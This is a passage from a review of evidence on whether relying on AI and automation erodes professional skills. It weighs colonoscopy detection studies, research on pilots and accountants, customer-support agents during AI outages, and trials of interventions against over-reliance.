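Another clue favours a real decline in performance. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the introduction of AI as before (0.063 per colonoscopy compared with 0.062). We would expect this if they had begun to overlook small adenomas but still noticed large ones. If the later patients had just been healthier, advanced adenomas should also have become rarer. However, the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of about half, so this evidence is weak too.

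Disuse does not easily explain such a rapid fall. The analysis includes an average of only 39 colonoscopies with AI per endoscopist, and they still did nearly half of their procedures without it. They are unlikely to have lost in three months skills they had practised for decades. If AI did cause the fall, a change in attention or effort is a more plausible explanation than a loss of knowledge.

### The letters and the authors' reply

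The journal published three letters about the study in December 2025. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when CADe reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may focus less on looking for them and more on exposing the whole lining or judging what they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

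If their account is right, something else should improve as unaided detection declines. The Polish data show no such improvement, since the adenoma detection rate (ADR) with AI was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. But the study didn't measure how much of the colon lining endoscopists exposed, which might have improved.

In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was on. They infer that users wait for the boxes instead of searching systematically. That may well happen while the software is running, but the habit would have to persist with the software off to explain the Polish result, and the experiment doesn't show that it does.

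Levartovsky and Kopylov also raise the issue of sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that can become cancerous and that the Polish ADR did not include. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. Nobody has tested this. They also agree with Kyle Lam, who wrote the remaining letter, that the effect on less experienced endoscopists matters, and they call their own study "hypothesis-generating".

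Other accounts have overstated the strength of this result. A 2026 review by Heudel, Crochet and Filori wrongly calls the study a "multicenter randomized trial". The confusion may come from the trial in which the study was nested, which randomised whether AI was on or off once the centres had it. This allows a fair comparison between the ADRs of 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. But the deskilling claim is based on the drop from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% without it afterwards, and nobody randomised patients or doctors to those periods. Heudel and colleagues also write that the ADR "remained stable" with AI, although the study has no earlier rate with AI for comparison.

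### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The analysis covers 5,013 procedures. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two results don't come from rival research groups.

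Pedersen and colleagues counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, instead of using the ADR. Norway's national quality register uses this measure because it doesn't require laboratory results. "Experienced" endoscopists had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial and "inexperienced" ones between 100 and 1,000.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
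|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Both odds ratios account for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for patient characteristics only where the phase already showed some sign of an effect.

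For the experienced group, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A change in the mix of patients probably explains part of the observed fall of 1.1 points. The share of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer dropped from 11.4% to 8.0%, and experienced endoscopists found polyps almost twice as often in these patients as in patients with symptoms. This change alone would lower the detection rate by about 0.8 points.

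There were also large individual changes that the average doesn't show. Three of the six experienced endoscopists found polyps less often after the AI was removed, and three found them more often. One endoscopist's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although the second did only 47 procedures in the last phase. A study of so few endoscopists can have a different result if one or two drop out.

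CADe clearly helped the inexperienced group while it was on, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). Its effect afterwards is much less certain, because three of the group's seven endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. All three had found polyps less often than the group average from the start, so their small share of colonoscopies in that phase raised the group's average. If each of the seven had kept their detection rate from before AI use, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%, so the observed 36.3% is no evidence that they learned from the AI.

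It isn't good evidence against a loss of skill either. Patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make polyps more likely. On average, about 17 months had passed since the first phase, and the endoscopists should have improved through practice in that time. These changes could hide a loss of skill or a failure to gain it. Pedersen and colleagues say that their results are evidence against the idea that CADe erodes skills, at least in inexperienced endoscopists, but to support that conclusion they would need a comparison group of trainees who never used CADe.

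### Studies that report maintained or improved performance

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had CADe, and the endoscopists worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

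They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up how far results depart from a target. With a target of 25%, for example, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma could add 0.75 to the total and one that finds none could subtract 0.25. After 40 procedures, an endoscopist with ten detections would be at 0, and one with 12 would be at +2. On a plot of the total, a rising line means the endoscopist is above the target, but it shows improvement only if it gets steeper.

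In procedures without CADe, the ADR trend accelerated for endoscopists whose ADR had been at least 25% before CADe was introduced and did not change significantly for the others. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline. However, experience gained over the three years could have masked a loss of skill, and the study had no group of endoscopists who had never used CADe. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces differences between patients in rooms with and without CADe, but not between patients in 2021 and 2023.

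Even after matching, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without CADe and 16 in the group with it, which prompted a critical letter. Okumura's answer, *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), points out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists would hardly need AI to see them. Unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. This is a reasonable defence of CADe, but it means that the matching was imperfect. The reply mentions skill transfer as a possible reason for the good unaided results and accepts that the study's design makes this effect hard to separate from the direct effects of CADe.

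In a conference abstract from Montreal, *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) examined a different skill, how well endoscopists could identify a polyp's type by looking at it, with or without software that suggests a diagnosis. The data cover 2,855 polyps and 30 endoscopists between January 2021 and July 2025. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4% a month with the software (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 4.9%) and by 1.1% a month without it (−0.3% to 2.5%).

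Oleksiw and colleagues interpret the faster rise as support for "upskilling", meaning that endoscopists learn from the software's feedback. But performance with AI can also improve because endoscopists learn when to trust the software, which would be a positive habituation effect. Upskilling in the sense relevant here would improve unaided diagnoses, which did not improve significantly. However, the unaided diagnoses came from all 30 endoscopists, including 12 who never used the software. The unaided accuracy of the ten who used it in at least three-quarters of their colonoscopies would be more informative.

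The most favourable result for trainees comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with and without CADe. Those trained with CADe had an ADR 5.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6) and spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the tube.

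If they were working without AI by then, this is the opposite of never-skilling. But the comparison involves only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Although the 6,000 patients make the interval narrow, one group may simply have contained better or more careful doctors.

### What the Veterans Affairs study adds

The largest recent study covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. Dominitz and colleagues compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received CADe devices between October 2022 and February 2023 with 97 that did not. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

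The study does not report how well endoscopists at the equipped facilities performed without AI after they had started using it. The 54.9% figure is for the facilities as a whole once they had the devices, and Dominitz and colleagues say that potential deskilling "remains undetermined". *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial accompanying the study, which warns that CADe could hide gaps in trainees' skills until the trainees lose access to it.

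Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling in the control groups may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe in randomised trials. In their own data, AI seems to add three percentage points to the ADR when aided colonoscopies are compared with unaided ones from the same months, but the ADR with AI is three points lower than the unaided ADR before AI was introduced. Zhou objects that one would have to check in each trial whether the endoscopists in the control group had used CADe.

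The Veterans Affairs study largely avoids the problem because its control facilities did not receive the devices. The ADR at the equipped facilities still rose by 4.9 points relative to the controls. Deskilling in the control group therefore can't fully explain the benefit, although it may have inflated the larger gains in some trials.

The control facilities also show how much the ADR can drift without AI. Their ADR fell by 0.7 points, far less than in the Polish study, but that figure is an average over 97 facilities and 547 endoscopists. Changes at individual facilities tend to cancel out in such an average, but can't be expected to in a study of four centres.

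### Why the results differ

| Study | When endoscopists worked without AI | Period | Measure | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days when AI was off | About 3 months before and after | ADR | Fell by 6.0 points |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group | After complete removal | Three phases within 3.5 years | Polyps of 5 mm or more | Fell by 1.1 points, not significant |
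| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI | 3 years | ADR | No decline |
| Oleksiw and colleagues | On polyps diagnosed without AI | 4.5 years | Correct diagnosis of polyps | No significant change |
| Dominitz and colleagues | Not reported separately | Before and after deployment | ADR | Not reported |

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists (0.76 to 1.12) excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps the Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89), so an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both. From the Norwegian starting level, that would be a fall of about two to five percentage points. By a rough calculation that ignores the different outcome measures, two studies of the same true effect would differ by at least as much as these two do about 7% of the time.

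Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegians could also have had a short dip immediately after the removal that doesn't show in their averages. This explanation fits those two studies but not the Japanese one, in which endoscopists also moved between rooms with and without AI and showed no decline. The Japanese study could still have missed an early fall that reversed within its three years.

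Lesion size may matter more. In a trial by Repici and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, CADe mainly increased detection of adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If endoscopists come to rely on CADe mainly for the smallest polyps, they should first get worse at finding those polyps without it, and a measure that counts only lesions of 5 mm or more would miss much of the decline. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation.

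Such a loss would also be less harmful than the fall in ADR implies, since very small polyps rarely become cancerous. But another weakness of the Norwegian measure is that endoscopists estimate polyp size by eye, so someone who begins to call 4 mm polyps 5 mm would appear to detect more.

The amount of exposure doesn't explain the difference. The experienced Norwegians did an average of 181 colonoscopies with AI, more than four times the number per endoscopist in the Polish analysis. The Norwegian group used Medtronic's GI Genius and the Polish group used Olympus's ENDO-AID, but Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison that found only minor differences between manufacturers' systems.

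How much the endoscopists relied on the AI could matter more than how often it was on, because someone who ignores its alerts has no reason to stop searching for polyps. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career ones distrusted the system, found its false alarms distracting and stopped using it.

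This could explain why the experienced Norwegian endoscopists did not benefit from CADe and showed no clear decline after using it. It makes the Polish result more puzzling, because those endoscopists had decades of experience and should have been among the least reliant on AI. The AI switched on automatically, so they could not avoid it as easily, but the interview study is too small to establish how much attention they paid to it.

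The studies don't establish that using CADe makes experienced endoscopists worse at colonoscopy without it. The only study that reports a clear fall in unaided performance has no comparison group and took place while the mix of patients was changing. The other studies don't rule out a decline, because a loss of a few percentage points is compatible with the Norwegian data and could have gone unnoticed in Japan. The evidence on trainees is even weaker.

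### A trial that could resolve the conflict

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works with and without AI in a random order. A larger trial that randomises whole facilities would better address the conflicting findings from Poland and Norway, because it could compare alternating use of AI with its complete removal. The Veterans Health Administration would suit this trial if enough of its facilities still have no CADe.

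Researchers could randomly divide the equipped facilities into three groups. One would keep AI on, one would alternate between days with and without it, and one would switch it off for several months. Comparing them with facilities that had never had CADe, on the same dates, would account for seasonal effects and national changes in who gets a colonoscopy. Because the facilities that had never had CADe would not be randomly assigned, the researchers would also need each facility's ADR from before the devices arrived.

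The trial would have to record adenomas by size, sessile serrated lesions, withdrawal times and the reason for each colonoscopy. It would also put patients at a disadvantage if the benefit of CADe in the Veterans Affairs study is real, because endoscopists would find adenomas in about five fewer patients out of every 100 with CADe switched off.

If Pedersen's explanation is right, unaided ADR should be lower at the facilities that alternate, and should dip only briefly, if at all, at those that switch the AI off. If deskilling is lasting, ADR should stay low for months after the switch-off. If unaided detection at both kinds of facility stayed level with detection at facilities that had never had CADe, a change in the patients would become the most likely explanation for the fall in ADR in Poland.

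## Long-run evidence from aviation, accounting and other automated work

In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection without AI fell within about three months. Research on forgetting indicates how much skill people can lose in that time. To study the effects over many years, researchers have to look at older automation, which pilots and accountants used long before hospitals used AI.

### How fast unused skills fade

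*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. Performance was almost unchanged immediately after training, but 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without use. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed.

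*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) analysed 457 reports and estimated the skill loss per month. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that this loss continues at the same rate.

| What researchers measured | Loss per month, in standard deviations | Half of the gains from training lost after | All gains lost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
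| Speed | 0.06 | 13 months | 26 months |
| A mixture of both | 0.06 | 11 months | 22 months |

Three months without any practice would lower accuracy by about 0.24 standard deviations. Someone who was average at the end of training would drop to about the 41st percentile of the original group. The Polish endoscopists had far more experience than a recent trainee and never stopped working unaided, so ordinary forgetting should have reduced their accuracy by less. This is another reason to doubt that disuse explains the fall in their detection rate.

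These estimates don't transfer directly to diagnosis. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the 2025 paper, counts only skills that involve movement and excludes tests in which people recognise or describe the right answer. Its definition would include steering a colonoscope but not recognising a tumour on a mammogram. The older finding that cognitive skills and accuracy suffer most suggests that skill in reading scans may decay more than skill in steering a colonoscope.

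The meta-analyses also measure skill loss from the end of training, so they may be a poor guide to loss in people who have used a skill for decades. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. Most had probably never needed these skills in between, whereas a radiologist who reads scans with AI every day still gets some practice.

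Tatel and Ackerman warn that people can relearn a skill while researchers are testing it. A hospital that asked its radiologists to read 200 old images without AI could therefore miss a loss of skill that was obvious in the first 20. Those first images matter most for predicting how the radiologists would perform in an unexpected outage.

### What airline pilots can still do by hand

Pilots of modern airliners enter the route into a flight management computer, which navigates while the autopilot moves the controls. Another system warns them of faults. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots managed without this help. The 16 pilots flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and had an average of 17,844 flight hours, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each pilot took part in about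 five hours of sessions based on a NASA simulator, with a copilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, and Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but largely intact. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in four of 48 cases with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 when they steered by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and seven of 48 when they had neither aid. Chance could explain these differences. Pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two manual conditions and two of 32 in the other.

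The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised.

| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune in to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
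| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

All but one pilot made at least one of these errors. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to operate the radio equipment. They made the serious mistakes when they lost track of where the aircraft was or what they had to do next, which the computer normally tracks for them.

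The researchers also created three instrument faults and switched off the warnings without telling the pilots.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left the assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left the assigned heading |
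| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but three-quarters of them followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off, even though the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose and only five added power. Half the pilots then set off the warning at least three more times. If the same is true of doctors, a radiologist who senses that the AI is wrong about an image may still struggle to work out the right answer.

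### Automation, age and recent practice

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, late in a long career. They had no earlier scores for the same people and no comparison group that had flown with less automation, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost or why. Pilots may have made some of the same errors before cockpits were automated, and others may reflect age.

Recent practice may also explain the gap between steering and navigating. Eleven of the 16 pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, although only two also switched off the flight director. None practised navigating with radio beacons. The pilots may have retained steering better than navigating because they still practised it, not because it is a different type of skill.

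A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues took as their model, partly separates these explanations. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated. Four months is too short for ageing to matter, and the pilots had practised neither kind of skill in the meantime, so the type of skill does seem to explain some of the difference. But they had stopped flying altogether, which differs from supervising an autopilot.

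In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues studied how airline pilots' handling of the aircraft related to their recent flying experience. Casner and colleagues cite them for the finding that manual skills also decline without practice. Pilots choose how often to fly by hand, within their airline's rules, and those who do it more may have been better at it already. To isolate the effect of automation, an airline would have to randomly assign pilots of similar age and experience to different amounts of hand-flying, and test them before and after.

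Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose navigation skills when they stop following what the computer does. During a test, the researchers asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that pilots made more errors because they were distracted during the test, not because they had lost skill over the years.

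### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The best-documented case in office work comes from a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which replaced a specialised accounting program in 2015. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what happened next, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a longer paper on the same firm. The two papers give different lengths of time for the accountants' use of the program. The 2018 paper gives more than a decade, a figure that Lenharo repeats, and the 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Both periods are longer than any of the colonoscopy studies.

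The program applied fixed rules, so it was not AI in the modern sense. It calculated depreciation, which spreads the cost of things like buildings and vehicles over several years. Finnish companies may record different amounts of depreciation in their accounts and their tax returns, and the program kept track of the difference. It also filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The accountants remained legally responsible for the results, but their position was closer to that of Bainbridge's plant operators than to that of a radiologist who decides each case.

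The firm's new system left most of this work to the accountants. They had asked for certain features before the change, but couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The firm had turned down as a luxury a feature that allocated the differences between accounts and tax. Nobody did this by hand because nobody realised it had to be done. The error was discovered when balance sheets no longer matched and clients and the tax office began to ask questions.

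Two of the accountants interviewed for the first paper could not do depreciation by hand, for different reasons. One had done it before the program was introduced but had forgotten how, which is deskilling. The other had never done it and had seen no reason to learn, which is never-skilling. The old program provided explanations of its calculations on request, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One said she had had "no worries whatsoever" about relying on the program.

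### Why the managers didn't notice

As long as the program worked, the accountants' reports were correct and the tax office had few questions, so the managers saw no sign that anything was wrong. They had appointed one accountant to attend outside training and pass on what they learned, but they only encouraged the others to attend and never tested what anyone could do without the program. That accountant left soon after the firm dropped the program, taking much of the remaining expertise. When the head of the unit, who knew the work well, asked an accountant where a number in a tax report came from, she was surprised that the accountant could only say it came from the program.

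Rinta-Kahila and colleagues turn this into a model of two feedback loops. In one, people who rely on a program pay less attention, lose skill and find the work harder, which makes them rely on it more. In the other, good results make managers less inclined to insist on training. The mathematical models described earlier leave out this second loop, because in them only the individual decides how much to delegate. The researchers built their model from this one case, so the case can't also be used to test it. They showed the model to other accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work, but that doesn't establish that it is correct.

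The accountants rebuilt their skills slowly. They studied tax rules, compared their own calculations with old records and copied the program's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic. They also wrote manuals for one another. The firm made training compulsory and paid the program's supplier to sort out the hardest cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One accountant who used to do this work on the side now spent most of her time on it.

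The firm could recover partly because the old program's results were still available to check against and its supplier still had experts. To recover in the same way, a hospital would need stored images with confirmed diagnoses and colleagues who can still read them unaided.

A single case like this can show that skilled, legally responsible professionals can lose an important skill for years without their managers noticing, but not how often this happens. The researchers came to the firm to study automation in general and turned to skill loss when they found it. They would have had less to write about at a firm that switched programs without trouble. They also relied on people's memories, since nobody had measured the accountants' skills before or after. Some of the disruption happened because a key employee left and the change was poorly planned, which would have caused trouble even if no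 one had forgotten anything.

### Customer support during AI outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found the opposite among customer-support agents. They studied 5,172 agents, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses by chat. Starting in late 2020, some agents got an assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. It was based on an OpenAI GPT language model and trained further on the company's own conversations, with those of the best agents labelled. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

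During occasional outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, agents who had used it still resolved more problems per hour than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. We would expect the opposite if using the assistant had weakened their skills.

Outages are informative because neither the agents nor the researchers chose them. A support agent in the middle of a chat couldn't opt out of working without AI, as METR's programmers could. Agents also couldn't prepare, as they might for a test, or try harder because someone was watching. Outages therefore give some evidence of how people do their ordinary work right after losing the AI. The comparison could still be distorted if outages were more common at busy times or if agents put off difficult problems until the assistant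 came back.

The result also depends on what the agents' performance is compared with. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of this research, reports that agents who had used the assistant did better during outages than those who had never used it. But the agents who received it were better from the start, resolving 2.0 problems per hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The main analysis in *Generative AI at Work* allows for this by comparing each agent with their own past. Because agents usually improve with experience, it also adjusts for time in the job. The larger gains among agents who followed the suggestions closely are harder to attribute to experience, though these agents may also have been the keenest to learn.

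### How support work differs from diagnosis

Many support agents are beginners, since by industry estimates about 60% leave their job each year. A typical agent therefore has a lot to learn and little established skill to lose, unlike a radiologist with 20 years' experience. The agents could improve on average even if the most skilled among them, who are most like medical experts, got worse.

Agents could also learn from the complete replies the assistant showed them, which were modelled on the work of the best people in the company and which they could remember and reuse. People can't learn from detection software in this way, because the box it draws around a polyp shows where the polyp is but not how to search for the next one. Agents also found out much sooner than radiologists do whether they had been right, since a chat lasted about 40 minutes on average.

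The agents also kept practising, because the assistant made no suggestion when it had too little data on a problem, and they regularly had to write their own replies. They also had to read each suggestion before sending it. The Finnish accountants could submit a finished report without understanding how the program had produced it. This difference may explain why the agents learned from their software while the accountants lost skills, but the two workplaces differ in too many other ways to be sure.

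Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as medium-run effects in a single company, so the study also does not supply the years of exposure that AI research lacks. A less reassuring finding is that the best agents followed the assistant more closely over time, even though its suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. If these agents write fewer replies of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from and may handle new problems poorly.

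### What surveys of professionals can tell

Lenharo reports a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Lenharo doesn't say who paid for the survey, how many people answered or how they were selected. Without those details, the percentages can't be taken as estimates for all US physicians and nurses, because people who are already worried may be more likely to answer.

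Even a representative survey would measure how much people worry about losing their skills, not whether they have lost them. METR's programmers misjudged their own speed. The Finnish accountants were losing a skill they were legally responsible for, but the loss didn't trouble them as long as the program worked. The least worried people in a hospital could therefore be those who have stopped checking the AI, while a radiologist who still reads every image unaided might worry a great deal without having lost any skill.

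## Ways to keep skills and evidence current, and how well they are tested

The Finnish accounting firm didn't discover what its staff could no longer do until it dropped the software. Hospitals can act earlier by giving doctors practice without AI and by regularly checking how well the model and the team perform. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but mostly within a single session. None of the trials below measured experts' unaided performance months later, so they can't show whether these methods preserve established skills.

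### Scheduled work without AI

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends that people alternate between work with and without AI, get feedback on their unaided work and take on harder tasks over time. The paper does not test this schedule.

The colonoscopy studies come closest to a test, because endoscopists in Poland and Japan alternated in this way. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of their procedures without AI. The Japanese rate did not fall. Neither study compared alternation with continuous use of AI, so regular unaided work may have prevented a larger loss or made no difference.

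The loss in detection is easier to estimate. In the Veterans Affairs study, computer-aided detection raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 4.9 percentage points. At that rate, an endoscopist who does 300 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for 30 of them would find adenomas in one or two fewer patients a year. To make up for this, practising without the software would have to keep the ADR in the other 270 procedures about half a point higher than it would otherwise be. A trial would need roughly 130,000 colonoscopies in each group to detect such a small difference, so a hospital could not tell from its own records whether the schedule was worthwhile.

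### The objection that patients pay for the practice

A patient who comes in on a day without AI takes a risk so that doctors will be better prepared for other patients. This is hard to justify if trials have shown that the AI helps, especially if nobody tells the patient. This objection is weaker where the benefit is uncertain. For example, MASAI did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

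Doctors can also practise on archived or simulated cases, which puts no current patient at risk. For radiologists, reading old scans is close to their real work, and they can learn the correct answer immediately instead of years later. Archived cases suit endoscopists less well, because a recorded colonoscopy lets them practise spotting polyps but not steering the camera to reveal hidden ones. They would need a simulator to practise that. Archived cases also take working time, and doctors who know they are practising may search more or less carefully than usual.

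A hospital can avoid most of this conflict by showing the AI's advice only after the doctor has reached a conclusion. The doctor then practises on real patients, who still get the benefit of the AI. This is easier with a scan than with a colonoscopy, where the endoscopist would have to go back to look at anything the software had found.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Doctors who record their own answer before seeing the AI's might also find it easier to reject wrong advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was then right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five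 of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants, chosen at random, answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw it first.

The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases and each case had only two possible answers, so the share of correct answers in those cases equals the share of wrong advice that people overrode. It was 52% among those who answered before seeing the AI's answer and 65% among those who saw the AI's answer first. A rough 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. So the experiment doesn't show that answering first does harm, but it gives no sign that it helps.

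Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. Their final answers did, because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case. Almost half of the participants also had no professional experience, so experienced doctors might do better.

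*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two orders with 70 US physicians, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial mainly shows how well physicians used a capable model rather than how well they resisted its mistakes.

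Answering first took an average of 57 seconds (9%) longer per case, which was not a significant difference. It took 92 seconds longer when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced the AI's analysis, although the researchers had told the model to work independently. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore get the AI's opinion before giving it the doctor's.

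Neither trial later tested participants' unaided performance. Schlicker and colleagues say an independent assessment may help preserve diagnostic skill, which is plausible because it requires doctors to keep doing the whole task. It also gives the hospital the doctors' initial answers, which it needs to measure over-reliance. These are better reasons to adopt the practice than the hope that it will help doctors catch the AI's errors.

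### Prompts that force reflection

Recording an answer first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. Others delay the advice or ask users why it might be wrong. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Three forcing functions, however, failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who disliked effortful thinking.

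The main drawback is that these interventions can annoy users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Doctors who see the same prompt a hundred times a day may click through it without thinking, and a one-session experiment would not show this. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, add that some interventions seem to make over-reliance worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. The trial of warnings among 72 physicians mentioned earlier, in which scores rose by 7.6 points, is more encouraging, but it too measured only immediate decisions.

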